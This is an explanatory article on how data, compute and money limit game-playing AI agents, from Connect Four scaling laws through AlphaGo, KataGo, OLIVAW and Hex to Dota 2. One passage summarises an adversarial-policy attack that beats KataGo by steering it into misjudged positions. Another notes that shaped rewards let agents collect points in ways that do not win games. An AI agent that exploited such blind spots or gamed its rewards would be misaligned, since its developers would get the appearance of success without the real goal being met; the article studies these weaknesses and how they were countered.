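# What Limits Game and Task AI: Data, Compute and Cost

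## Data, compute and money: what each means and how to tell which is the limit

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses actions and receives a score based on the results. Researchers have built agents that play board and video games, repair software, operate office programs and control robots. Most current agents are neural networks, which are large formulas with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means changing those numbers step by step to improve the agent's choices.

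Training an agent takes three inputs. Data is whatever the agent learns from. Compute is the amount of calculation, which researchers count in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations, such as one addition). Money pays for both, and for the people who do the work. Much of what researchers know about how these inputs limit an agent comes from games, because games have fixed rules and clear results, and a computer can run them repeatedly.

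### A small game as the example

Connect Four is small enough to serve as a complete example. Two players take turns dropping tokens into an upright board with seven columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, rated a pool of 1,326 agents on it. Training on this game takes little compute, and the agents can be checked against a solver, a program that plays perfectly.

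An agent's environment is the game, software or physical setting in which it acts. In a board game, the environment consists of the board, the rules and the opponent. On each turn the agent receives one observation, the current board. Each observation is called a frame, and researchers count experience in frames. A complete game, or one complete attempt at any other task, is a rollout. Connect Four games in Neumann and Gros's training runs averaged about 25 moves, so a million frames amount to roughly 40,000 games.

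A simulator is a program that reproduces an environment, so that an agent can practise faster than real time and in many copies at once. A simulator for Connect Four is short and exact, while one for a robot folding laundry is long and inexact.

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that lead to reward. A Connect Four agent might receive a reward only at the end of the game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so that one number is its only feedback on a dozen or so of its own moves, some of which were probably bad. Good moves appear in more wins than losses, so over many games the agent learns to favor them.

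Neumann and Gros used AlphaZero, a method DeepMind developed for chess, shogi and Go that adds search to the trial and error. The network takes in a position, estimates who will win and gives a probability for each move. The program uses these outputs to explore many possible continuations, then chooses a move based on the results. Afterwards, training adjusts the win estimate towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards the search's choices. All the games are self-play, meaning the agent plays against copies of itself. Both sides start out playing roughly at random and improve together.

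Imitation learning instead trains the network on games by good human players, adjusting it to predict which column the human chose. This gets an agent to a decent level quickly, but it needs game records, and an agent that only copies has no obvious way to become better than the people it copies. Many projects begin with imitation and continue with self-play.

To say how strong the result is, researchers mostly use Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts how often one beats the other. If the players have ratings r_i and r_j, the expected score of player i (a win counts 1, a draw one half) is

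E_i = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

A 200-point lead in Elo rating means an expected score of 76%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so ratings from separate pools of players cannot be compared.

### Three things called data

People who say an agent is short of data may mean recorded human play, the agent's own experience, or tasks with graders, and these three run short for different reasons.

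Imitation learning trains on recorded human play, which accumulates only as fast as people play. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) collected all 173,776 ranked two-player games played over two months on the public ladder of Generals.io, an online war game on a grid, and used them to calculate ratings. Their simulator runs at over 40 million frames per second on one GPU, the kind of chip used for most AI training. Games between copies of their agent last about 730 turns, so the simulator could step through 173,776 of them in about three seconds, not counting the network's computation.

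Reinforcement learning trains on the agent's own experience. Sample efficiency is how well an agent performs for a given amount of this experience, and it depends partly on network size. Neumann and Gros found that larger networks reached higher Elo than smaller ones trained on the same number of positions.

Tasks with graders matter most for language models, which are trained on text and now also work as software agents. In Connect Four, one task can be used indefinitely because the rules grade every game. A language model learning to repair software needs thousands of training tasks, each with a different broken program, a software environment to work in, and an automatic grader that checks whether the repair succeeded. The model can attempt the same task many times using only more compute, but eventually it has little left to learn from it, and somebody has to write another task or find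 a way to generate one. Some video games fall between these two cases, because a program generates new levels on demand.

### How compute buys experience

For an agent that learns from frames, training compute obeys a simple identity, which Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, write as

C = M × D,

where D is the number of frames in training and M is the number of FLOPs spent on each frame. M serves as a measure of network size, since a bigger network does more arithmetic for every observation. Language-model researchers use the same identity in the form C = 6ND, with N parameters, D tokens (fragments of words) and about six operations per parameter per token.

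Search makes M much larger. In AlphaZero, the network evaluates a new position at each step of the search, so an agent that explores 100 continuations before a move spends about 100 times as many FLOPs on that move as it would without search. Neumann and Gros count compute this way. They leave out the backward passes, which are used to adjust the parameters, because their agents ran about 2,000 forward passes for each one, so nearly all the compute went into playing.

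If a simulator is fast and exact, more compute produces more data, because generating another million frames only requires running the game, and nobody has to find, record or label anything. A shortage of experience is then a shortage of compute. How to divide a fixed budget between M and D is a separate problem. In the reinforcement learning runs on the dungeon game NetHack in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), the best agents had both larger networks and more frames as the budget grew.

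The identity leaves out the simulator's computation, which can be large. Frame counts from different papers also may not be directly comparable. Straka and colleagues count one turn of the game as one frame, although both players see the board and each turn yields two training samples.

### One agent, priced and timed

Suppose an agent needs 10 billion frames to reach the strength its developers want, with a network that uses 1 billion FLOPs per frame. Then C = 10^9 × 10^10 = 10^19 FLOPs. These numbers are round but realistic. Zheng and colleagues used 10^19 FLOPs to train an agent for the survival game Craftax over 135 billion frames, or about 74 million FLOPs per frame. For the shooting game Starpilot, the rule they fitted gives roughly 1.2 billion FLOPs per frame at the same total.

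To turn FLOPs into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

cost = FLOPs / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

The peak speed of an H100, a widely rented Nvidia chip, is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOPs per second in the number format that Denain and Wu assume. At that speed the job would take 2.8 hours. Real training is far slower because the chip spends much of its time waiting. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of peak speed, a fraction called utilisation. At 10% utilisation the job needs 28 GPU-hours. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median posted price of $3.92 per hour for an H100 without a long contract in November 2026, so the job would cost about $110. It would cost $55 at 20% utilisation and $220 at 5%.

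These figures could be off by a lot. Denain and Wu were writing about language models, and their appendix uses a lower range, 1% to 10%, for this kind of training. At 1%, the bill rises to about $1,100. Rental prices also vary. The H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* was $6.62 per hour in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. Sarı found the H200, a newer chip, offered in the same week for anywhere from $2.09 to $13.78. Still, a student project could afford even the high estimate.

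The time it takes to gather the experience varies far more than the price of the calculation:

| Source of the frames | Frames per second | Time for 10 billion frames |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast Generals.io simulator, one GPU | 40 million | about 250 seconds |
| Older Generals.io simulator, 64-thread CPU | 8,800 | about 13 days |
| One robot | 10 | about 32 years |

One H100 at 10% utilisation can process about 99,000 frames of this agent per second. The fast simulator supplies frames some 400 times faster than that, so the chip is the limit and the run takes 28 hours. Straka and colleagues measured the simulator's speed with random moves and no network attached, which is the right figure for this comparison. With the older simulator, the chip would be idle most of the time, and renting a second chip would not shorten the run. With the robot, the chip would be idle more than 99.9% of the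 time. A thousand robots would cut the 32 years to under 12 days, but the project would have to pay for all of them.

Every row has the same agent, with the same network, 10 billion frames and 10^19 FLOPs. Only the environment's speed differs, and that is enough to move the limit from compute to data.

### Finding the binding limit

The limit is the input that would improve the agent most if increased, while increasing the others would do little. In the example, the limit can be calculated. Usually, though, nobody knows beforehand how many frames an agent will need, so researchers have to find the limit by experiment or comparison.

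The most direct way to find the limit is to vary one input and hold the others fixed. Straka and colleagues varied the compute used for learning. In each round of training, their agent plays a batch of games and then adjusts its network on the positions that came up. One version learned from all the positions, and others learned from only the 75%, 50% or 25% where a move had turned out much better or much worse than expected. Each version had five 24-hour runs on one GPU. After equal numbers of frames, all the versions were about equally strong, so the extra compute spent on the remaining positions had not helped. After equal hours, the selective versions led by 150 to 250 Elo, because their rounds took less time and they had played more games. The agents therefore lacked fresh experience, and because the simulator was so fast, they needed only more compute to get it. Since the result depends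 on whether frames or hours are fixed, a claim about which input is the limit should always state what was held constant.

Such an experiment covers only one setting, while a scaling law covers a range of them. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance or the best network size from the compute or data used. For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grows as compute to the power 0.55, provided that the network has the best size for that amount of compute. The ratio of two players' strengths determines the odds between them, so doubling the compute gives an agent an expected score of 59% against the original, and ten times the compute adds 220 Elo. When training is long enough that more compute no longer helps, strength grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.88, and doubling the network gives an expected score of 65%. An agent trained to that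 point is limited by its network size, and more games will not improve it. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, fitted power laws in network size and in frames across a range of environments, so the same analysis can be applied to games without an opponent.

Scaling laws stop applying at perfect play. The largest Connect Four agents came within ten Elo of the solver, and beyond that, data, compute and money are no longer the limit because there is nothing left to gain. Scaling laws can also fail outside the range of the data they were fitted to. Zheng and colleagues fitted theirs on runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs, then tested the predictions by training at 10^18 and 10^19. At 10^18, the predicted win rates were off by about six percentage points. At 10^19, the agents for both games were about 80 Elo weaker than predicted, an error of about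 11 percentage points in win rate. These predictions are good enough for planning a budget, though the errors grew with distance from the fitted range.

When a single run costs millions of dollars, nobody repeats it dozens of times to fit a curve, so researchers have to compare two projects that reached similar strength with different inputs. An extreme case is Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of the pieces. An industrial project with dozens of researchers and millions of dollars' worth of computation had not surpassed the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then described a system that beat the most decorated player in the game's history, although it cost only a few thousand dollars to train and used orders of magnitude less compute and data. By comparison, the earlier project had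 plenty of both but lacked a better training method. An experiment that varied only data and compute would not have shown this. But such comparisons are loose evidence, because two projects never differ in only one respect and the later team knows what the earlier one tried.

### What a cost figure includes

The $110 in the worked example pays for one final training run, the run that produces the finished agent, and assumes it works the first time. Developers also run experiments beforehand. The final run of Straka and colleagues took four GPUs for seven days, or 672 GPU-hours. Two of their published comparisons, one on selecting positions and one on the reward, needed at least 864 GPU-hours in total, not counting any experiments they did not report.

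At companies the gap is wider. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings gave better figures, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%. The error bars are wide, particularly for MiniMax, where one video model accounts for around 40% of the estimated training compute. In all three cases, though, most of the money went to trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models.

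Developers also pay for staff and for inference compute, the computation a trained agent uses when it acts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates partly from press reports that the AI company Anthropic had $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025. Research and development compute accounted for $4.1 billion, compute for serving customers for $2.7 billion, and staff and everything else for the remaining $2.9 billion. Z.ai, which has far fewer customers, spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, $72 million on staff and only $9 million on inference.

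A game agent can cost almost nothing to run. A laptop was enough to run the finished Generals.io agent in its public matches. An agent that searches before every move costs more to run, but developers can choose how much to spend on training and how much on running it. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Andy Jones's experiments with the board game Hex showed that training compute and inference compute can be traded for each other at a predictable rate.

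A published "training cost" usually covers only the final run. The figure of a few thousand dollars for the Stratego system, for example, leaves out the time of six researchers, whatever they spent on experiments, and the $1,300 fee that the human champion received under the agreed terms after losing the series.

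## Go and Hex: perfect simulators and falling compute bills

A short piece of code can reproduce the rules of Go exactly, so a program can practise as much as its developers can pay for. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. But there are far too many possible continuations for a program to try them all. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put Go at about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. A strong program therefore has to judge positions without playing them out and ignore most of the legal moves. In AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, neural networks did both.

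### AlphaGo and the limits of human records

DeepMind trained AlphaGo in stages. In the first, imitation learning, a network trained on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the human player's next move. It was right 57.0% of the time on positions it had not seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. DeepMind then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

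The last stage was to train a second network to predict the winner from a position, but there were too few human games for this. Neighboring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so at 150 moves per game, 30 million positions contain only about 200,000 separate results. The network memorized them, and its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had AlphaGo's networks play 30 million new games and took one position from each, after which the two errors were 0.226 and 0.234. Data had limited this part of the program, and DeepMind removed that limit by using compute to generate more.

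Human games were still useful for choosing moves. Inside AlphaGo's search, the imitation network worked better than the stronger self-play version, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one. In October 2015 the finished program, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, a result many had thought was a decade away. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

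### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 DeepMind stopped training its Go program on human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which starts from random play and knows only the rules. The AlphaZero method used for Connect Four grew out of AlphaGo Zero, and both use a single network that returns move probabilities, p, and a win estimate, v. AlphaGo Zero's training repeats four steps.

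1. Search. From the current position the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each one walks down a tree of possible continuations. At every branch it takes the move with the largest value of Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N), where Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of earlier visits and c is a constant. Moves that the network likes get an early look, and moves with good results get repeated ones. When the walk reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program adds that evaluation to the averages along the path.
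2. Play. The visit counts become a new set of move probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves the program picks at random in proportion to the counts, so that games differ, and after that it plays the most visited move. At the end the rules give the result z, +1 or −1.
3. Update. Training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term corrects the win estimate and the second the move probabilities.
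4. Test. After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and generates the next games.

The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. The network learns to approximate in one evaluation what the search needed 1,600 evaluations to produce, so the next search starts from better guesses.

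The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. At 150 moves each, that is about 735 million positions, roughly 25 times as many as AlphaGo had from KGS. At 0.4 seconds a move, more than a thousand games must have been running at once. The searches needed roughly a trillion network evaluations, while the updates used 1.4 billion training examples, so playing the games took nearly all of the computation.

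### Why human records stopped mattering

For comparison, DeepMind trained an identical network on the KGS games. It was stronger at first, and it stayed better at predicting professionals' moves and the results of their games. These better predictions did not make it the stronger player in the end, and the self-play program beat it within 24 hours.

After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero passed the version that had beaten Lee. At 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) against 48. Part of that margin came from better network design rather than self-play. DeepMind tested old and new designs on one fixed set of games and found that a more modern layout added over 600 Elo, and that merging the two networks into one added about another 600.

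A second run with a network twice as deep lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. DeepMind then held a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Program | Learned from | Hardware in play | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
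| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | self-play only | not listed | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative comparison for AlphaGo Zero, because it used the same learning method and network design but started from human games. Master lost their match 11–89. It also kept some hand-made inputs from the older programs, so the comparison is imperfect, but starting from human games clearly gave it no lasting advantage.

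AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), applied the method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with one set of settings. It dropped the 400-game test, so each self-play game used the latest network. AlphaGo Zero had also rotated and reflected each position to make eight training examples. AlphaZero did not, because this works only for Go, whose rules are the same when the board is rotated or reflected. In Go, AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after eight hours of training, and later beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40. In chess, it passed Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training, then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest.

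Those training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64 to train the networks. Eight hours on 5,000 chips is 40,000 chip-hours. With an exact simulator and no need for human records, the remaining limit was the cost of compute, which few laboratories could afford. The method also needs both players to see the whole board, so games with hidden information, such as Stratego, required other methods.

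### KataGo: the same strength for a fiftieth of the compute

ELF OpenGo, a public reproduction of AlphaZero, trained on thousands of GPUs for two weeks. It won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) described KataGo, which surpassed ELF's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, using about a fiftieth of the computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo had used 513 GPU-days by that point on the V100, an older Nvidia chip. Fifty times that would keep about 1,800 GPUs busy for two weeks, which is consistent with ELF's reported use of thousands of GPUs. Even at $3.92 an hour, the November 2026 price of a much faster H100, 513 GPU-days would cost less than $50,000.

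KataGo used the same simulator and still learned only from self-play with search, but changes to the search, the training and the network let it learn more from the same amount of compute. It mixes fast and full searches. Fast searches let it finish more games and so gather more wins and losses to learn from, but only full searches produce move probabilities worth training the network to copy. The network also makes extra predictions during training. KataGo does not use these to choose moves, but they let the network learn more from each game than it would from the result alone.

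It is less certain how much of this carries over to other games. Wu says that much of the speedup comes from changes that are not specific to Go and might transfer directly, while Go-specific techniques add further gains. Norelli and Panconesi (2021), in *OLIVAW*, object that some of those techniques bring back human knowledge in a significant way. Their example is a signal for ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in its training, so a hand-made hint plausibly saves many training games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) adds that finishing more long Go games may call for a different division of compute than supplying more carefully searched chess positions.

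### OLIVAW: Othello on free cloud accounts

Norelli and Panconesi wanted to know how far the cost could fall without such hints. Their program OLIVAW plays Othello, a game on an 8×8 board with about ten legal moves per position and 60 moves per game. They trained it on Colaboratory, Google's free cloud service for teaching and research. Nineteen people helped generate games from their own Google accounts, some of them on smartphones. The single training run took 30 days and produced about 50,000 games. Each game took 6 to 30 seconds on an old K80 GPU, so self-play took roughly 80 to 420 GPU-hours in total.

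Three changes to AlphaGo Zero's recipe kept the bill down:

- OLIVAW also learned from positions that the search had examined many times but that never occurred in the game. This doubled the training examples per game. These positions have no final result, so the search's own evaluation stands in for one.
- The search used 100 simulations per move in the early stages, then 200 and finally 400, where AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 throughout. Early networks are so weak that even a shallow search improves on them.
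- The training set covered only the last two generations of the program at first and the last five later on, so that the worst early games dropped out quickly.

Calculated the same way, OLIVAW needed roughly 1,000 to 4,000 times fewer network evaluations than AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Othello is a much simpler game than Go, which must explain much of the difference. Norelli and Panconesi could not afford the runs that would have separated the effects of their changes, so the evidence for each change comes from other people's experiments on smaller games.

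OLIVAW reportedly reached the level of the best human players and won several games against Edax, one of the strongest Othello programs, although it examined a couple of thousand positions per game where Edax examined tens of millions. Conventional Othello programs had been superhuman since before deep learning. The novelty was that OLIVAW reached its level with no knowledge of the game beyond the rules and with almost no money.

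### Hex: predicting the bill before paying it

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how compute requirements grow with a game's difficulty, which cannot be measured from a single system such as KataGo or OLIVAW. It used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex suits this because changing the board size changes the difficulty while the rules stay the same.

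Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and the runs varied in length. Jones also saved copies during training, which gave 2,800 agents, and every pair on the same board size played 1,024 games, about 700 million in all. Jones anchored the ratings by setting the Elo of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to zero. The training took about 500 GPU-hours and the matches another 100.

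For each board size, Jones took the best Elo that any agent had reached with a given amount of training compute. The resulting curve is flat at the level of random play, climbs in a straight line as compute multiplies, and goes flat again at perfect play. One formula fits the climbing part for all seven boards:

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(FLOPs) − 430 × (board size) − 4,400.

The Elo rating cannot rise above 0, which is perfect play, or fall below 570 − 270 × (board size), which is random play. Setting Elo to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play on a 9×9 board: log₁₀(FLOPs) = (430 × 9 + 4,400) / 510 ≈ 16.2, or about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOPs. An 8×8 board needs about 2.4 × 10^15. Each one-step increase in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 10^(430/510), or about seven.

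The bottom of the curve is less certain. Jones writes that with each step in board size, the compute needed for any improvement over random play rises fourfold and the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 Elo. The fitted values imply that the compute only about doubles and the gap grows by about 270 Elo.

Jones's main aim was to test whether the formula, fitted only to the small boards, could predict the curves for the others. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank exponentially as the fit included more small boards. A laboratory could therefore estimate the compute a hard problem needs from small runs on easy versions of it, provided that the easy versions are the same problem made smaller. Extended to a 19×19 board, the sevenfold rule would multiply the compute needed for 9×9 by about 280 million, but the experiment provides no evidence that the rule holds that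 far.

Jones also varied the amount of search at play time, from a tree of one position to a tree of 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about 15 times less search per move, until there was no search left to remove. Jones had expected search to need far less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move only for the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's play over every position it might meet.

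A developer can use this rate to work out when extra training is worthwhile. Suppose that training takes T units of compute and each move takes s. Training ten times longer uses an additional 9T and saves 14/15 of s on every move, so it recovers the extra compute after about 9.6 × T/s moves. If the original training used as much compute as a million moves of play, the break-even point is 9.6 million moves. An agent that serves the public all day should therefore train for longer, while one built for a single exhibition match should rely on heavy search.

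### How large the network should be

The formula for Hex gives the best result for a compute budget, but not how to divide that budget between a bigger network and more games. Neumann and Gros calculate the split for Connect Four by dividing their exponent for compute, 0.55, by the one for network size, 0.88, so the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.62. With ten times the compute, the best split is a network about four times larger and about 2.4 times as many positions. The exponents were almost identical for Pentago, which has up to 288 legal moves per position, compared with seven in Connect Four.

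Neumann and Gros then extended the line to DeepMind's compute budgets. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both had networks far smaller than the optimal size on that line, which would mean that DeepMind used too much of its compute on generating games and too little on larger networks. That inference is shaky because it stretches a fit from two small games well beyond its range. DeepMind's networks were also convolutional, so they reused each parameter at many points on the board, and their parameter counts are not directly comparable with those of the simple networks in the experiment.

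Slopes also differ from game to game. In Hex, ten times the compute adds about 510 Elo, but in Connect Four and Pentago it adds 220. Neumann and Gros do not know why, but they suggest the cause may be the type of game, or that Jones made networks both deeper and wider while they changed only the width.

### Positions that self-play rarely visits

All these curves measure agents against similar agents or against perfect play from the normal start of a game. Self-play can supply as many positions as the compute budget allows, but the sample is lopsided. Both sides choose moves that the current network rates highly, so a position that can arise only through several odd-looking moves hardly ever turns up, and the network's evaluation of it remains close to a guess. DeepMind knew of the problem and added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program might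 try any move. But the search can still reject a move that looks bad, so a long series of such moves remains very unlikely.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* turned this weakness into an attack on KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. The attacking program used KataGo's network design and training improvements, but it only had to learn to beat one fixed opponent, whereas an ordinary self-play agent has to do well against an opponent that improves along with it. The attacker won by steering KataGo into positions that KataGo misjudged, without playing good Go in general.

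By then KataGo's networks had absorbed over 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 30 times the amount KataGo had needed to first pass ELF, and its developers had already protected it against some known weaknesses. The extra compute went into more of the usual games, which made KataGo much stronger in the usual positions but left it vulnerable in unusual ones. A more direct remedy is to change where the games begin. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes starting some self-play games from stored positions so that the agent sees more than the continuations of ordinary openings, but this works only if a person or program knows which positions to store.

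### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo, July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, the first official series win by a human over the program. He had a two-stone handicap, so two of his black stones were on the board before KataGo's first move, a head start worth about 18 points. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*, Shin had five hours per game plus one 30-second overtime period, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and ran on four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, as Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reported. It could weigh 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

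International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, having spoiled a winning position with an error in the lower-right corner. He won the second by 4.5 points after 290 moves and the third by 11.5 points after 221. In the second game he followed a standard corner sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to create complications. After months of studying the program, Shin took a large lead and mostly protected it, an approach unlike the attack on KataGo's blind spots.

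The result was still a surprise. The Korea Herald's *Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat KataGo* notes that no professional had beaten the program in many unofficial matches, even with two extra stones, and that some had lost with four. Shin had put his own chances at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026), although Go software gives a player with a two-stone lead a 99% chance of winning. The two figures differ because such software learns its estimates from games between equals. An engine that starts 18 points behind is almost certain to lose to a copy of itself, but it can catch up when a human opponent makes errors.

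Shin also says in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) that KataGo does not take desperate risks even when it is behind, which may have the same cause. A gamble that would trouble a person seldom works against an equally strong copy, so self-play rarely rewards an engine for gambling.

Three games are a small sample, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Before the match, he said he could not win an even game. Chosun Online also reports an estimate that the 2016 AlphaGo would need three stones to play today's KataGo on equal terms. If that is right, Shin may now be stronger than the program that beat Lee. The commentator Park Jung-sang, himself a professional, said that without ten years of training with AI, even three stones would have been difficult.

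## Dota 2, StarCraft II and Minecraft: long games in which random play earns nothing

A beginner at Go finds out who won after about 150 moves. Many computer games take far more actions to produce a result. A match of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, in which an agent that acts 7.5 times a second makes roughly 20,000 decisions. StarCraft II matches last only about ten minutes but still take thousands of actions. In Minecraft, skilled players need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make a diamond tool, and the task has no opponent that a weak player could beat by chance.

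Long games make reinforcement learning harder in two ways. The first is the exploration problem. An untrained agent acts at random and may never find the sequence of actions that earns a reward. If a task needs 20 particular choices in a row and the agent has a one in ten chance of making each, it succeeds on average once in 10^20 attempts, and it has nothing to learn from until it does. If each right choice earned a reward, the agent could learn them one at a time, in perhaps a few hundred attempts altogether. The second difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to the result. A Connect Four agent has to spread one result over a dozen moves, while a Dota 2 team of five has to spread it over about 100,000.

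AlphaGo Zero's search helped with both problems, but search is much harder in these games because players see only part of the map. The number of possible actions at each step is also large, ranging from thousands in Dota 2 to about 10^26 in StarCraft II. The agents choose actions directly from their networks, without search, and relied instead on hand-written rewards, records of human play, or video.

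### Dota 2: points for small achievements

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. Weak computer-controlled fighters called creeps march constantly towards the enemy base, and a team wins by destroying the main building there.

OpenAI's first Dota 2 agent played a simpler version of the game with one player per side, and it beat top professionals in 2017. Its full-team agent, OpenAI Five, lost both its games at The International, the game's world championship, in August 2018. On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning champions, OG, 2–0.

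OpenAI Five learned from self-play, starting from random parameters. In the first games the heroes walked aimlessly around the map, as OpenAI (2018) reported, but within hours they had begun to collect gold, and within days they were using basic human strategies. They improved this quickly because winning was only one of many things that earned a reward. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list more than 20, including these:

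| Event | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 |
| Gaining 100 experience | 0.2 |
| Death of one's own hero | −1 |

Adding rewards for intermediate results is called reward shaping. OpenAI's team wrote the list once, from its own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. With shaping, an agent may learn to collect points in ways that do not win games. The training program subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own, so that the two teams could not both gain by leaving each other alone. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so a tower worth 3 points at the start was worth about 0.65 after half an hour. Without this reduction, the agent would earn most of its points late in the game, when heroes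 are much more powerful, and would neglect the opening.

A further setting, which OpenAI called team spirit, controlled how far the heroes shared their rewards. With team spirit τ, a hero who earned ρ while the team averaged ρ̄ received

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

The parameter τ sets how much the five heroes on a team share their rewards, from 0, where each hero learns only from its own, to 1, where all five share equally. Individual rewards make it easier to tell which hero's actions earned them, while shared rewards are closer to the team's real goal of winning. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training.

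Even with all these rewards, some plans take many minutes to produce results. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, so a reward n steps away counts only γ^n as much as an immediate one, where γ is slightly less than 1. Berner and colleagues define the agent's horizon as H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between actions. With γ = 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. When they continued training a skilled agent from that setting with longer horizons, up to 12 minutes, it won more games, though the gains shrank. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected such long plans to require fundamentally new methods.

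### Could the agent have learned from wins alone?

OpenAI twice trained Dota 2 agents with a reward only for winning or losing. In the version with one player per side, the agent trained about ten times more slowly and reached semi-professional level, below OpenAI's best agent. In the full game, Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment and rated the agent with TrueSkill, a scale similar to Elo on which random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The agent reached 155, compared with about 105 for a program of hand-written rules and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG.

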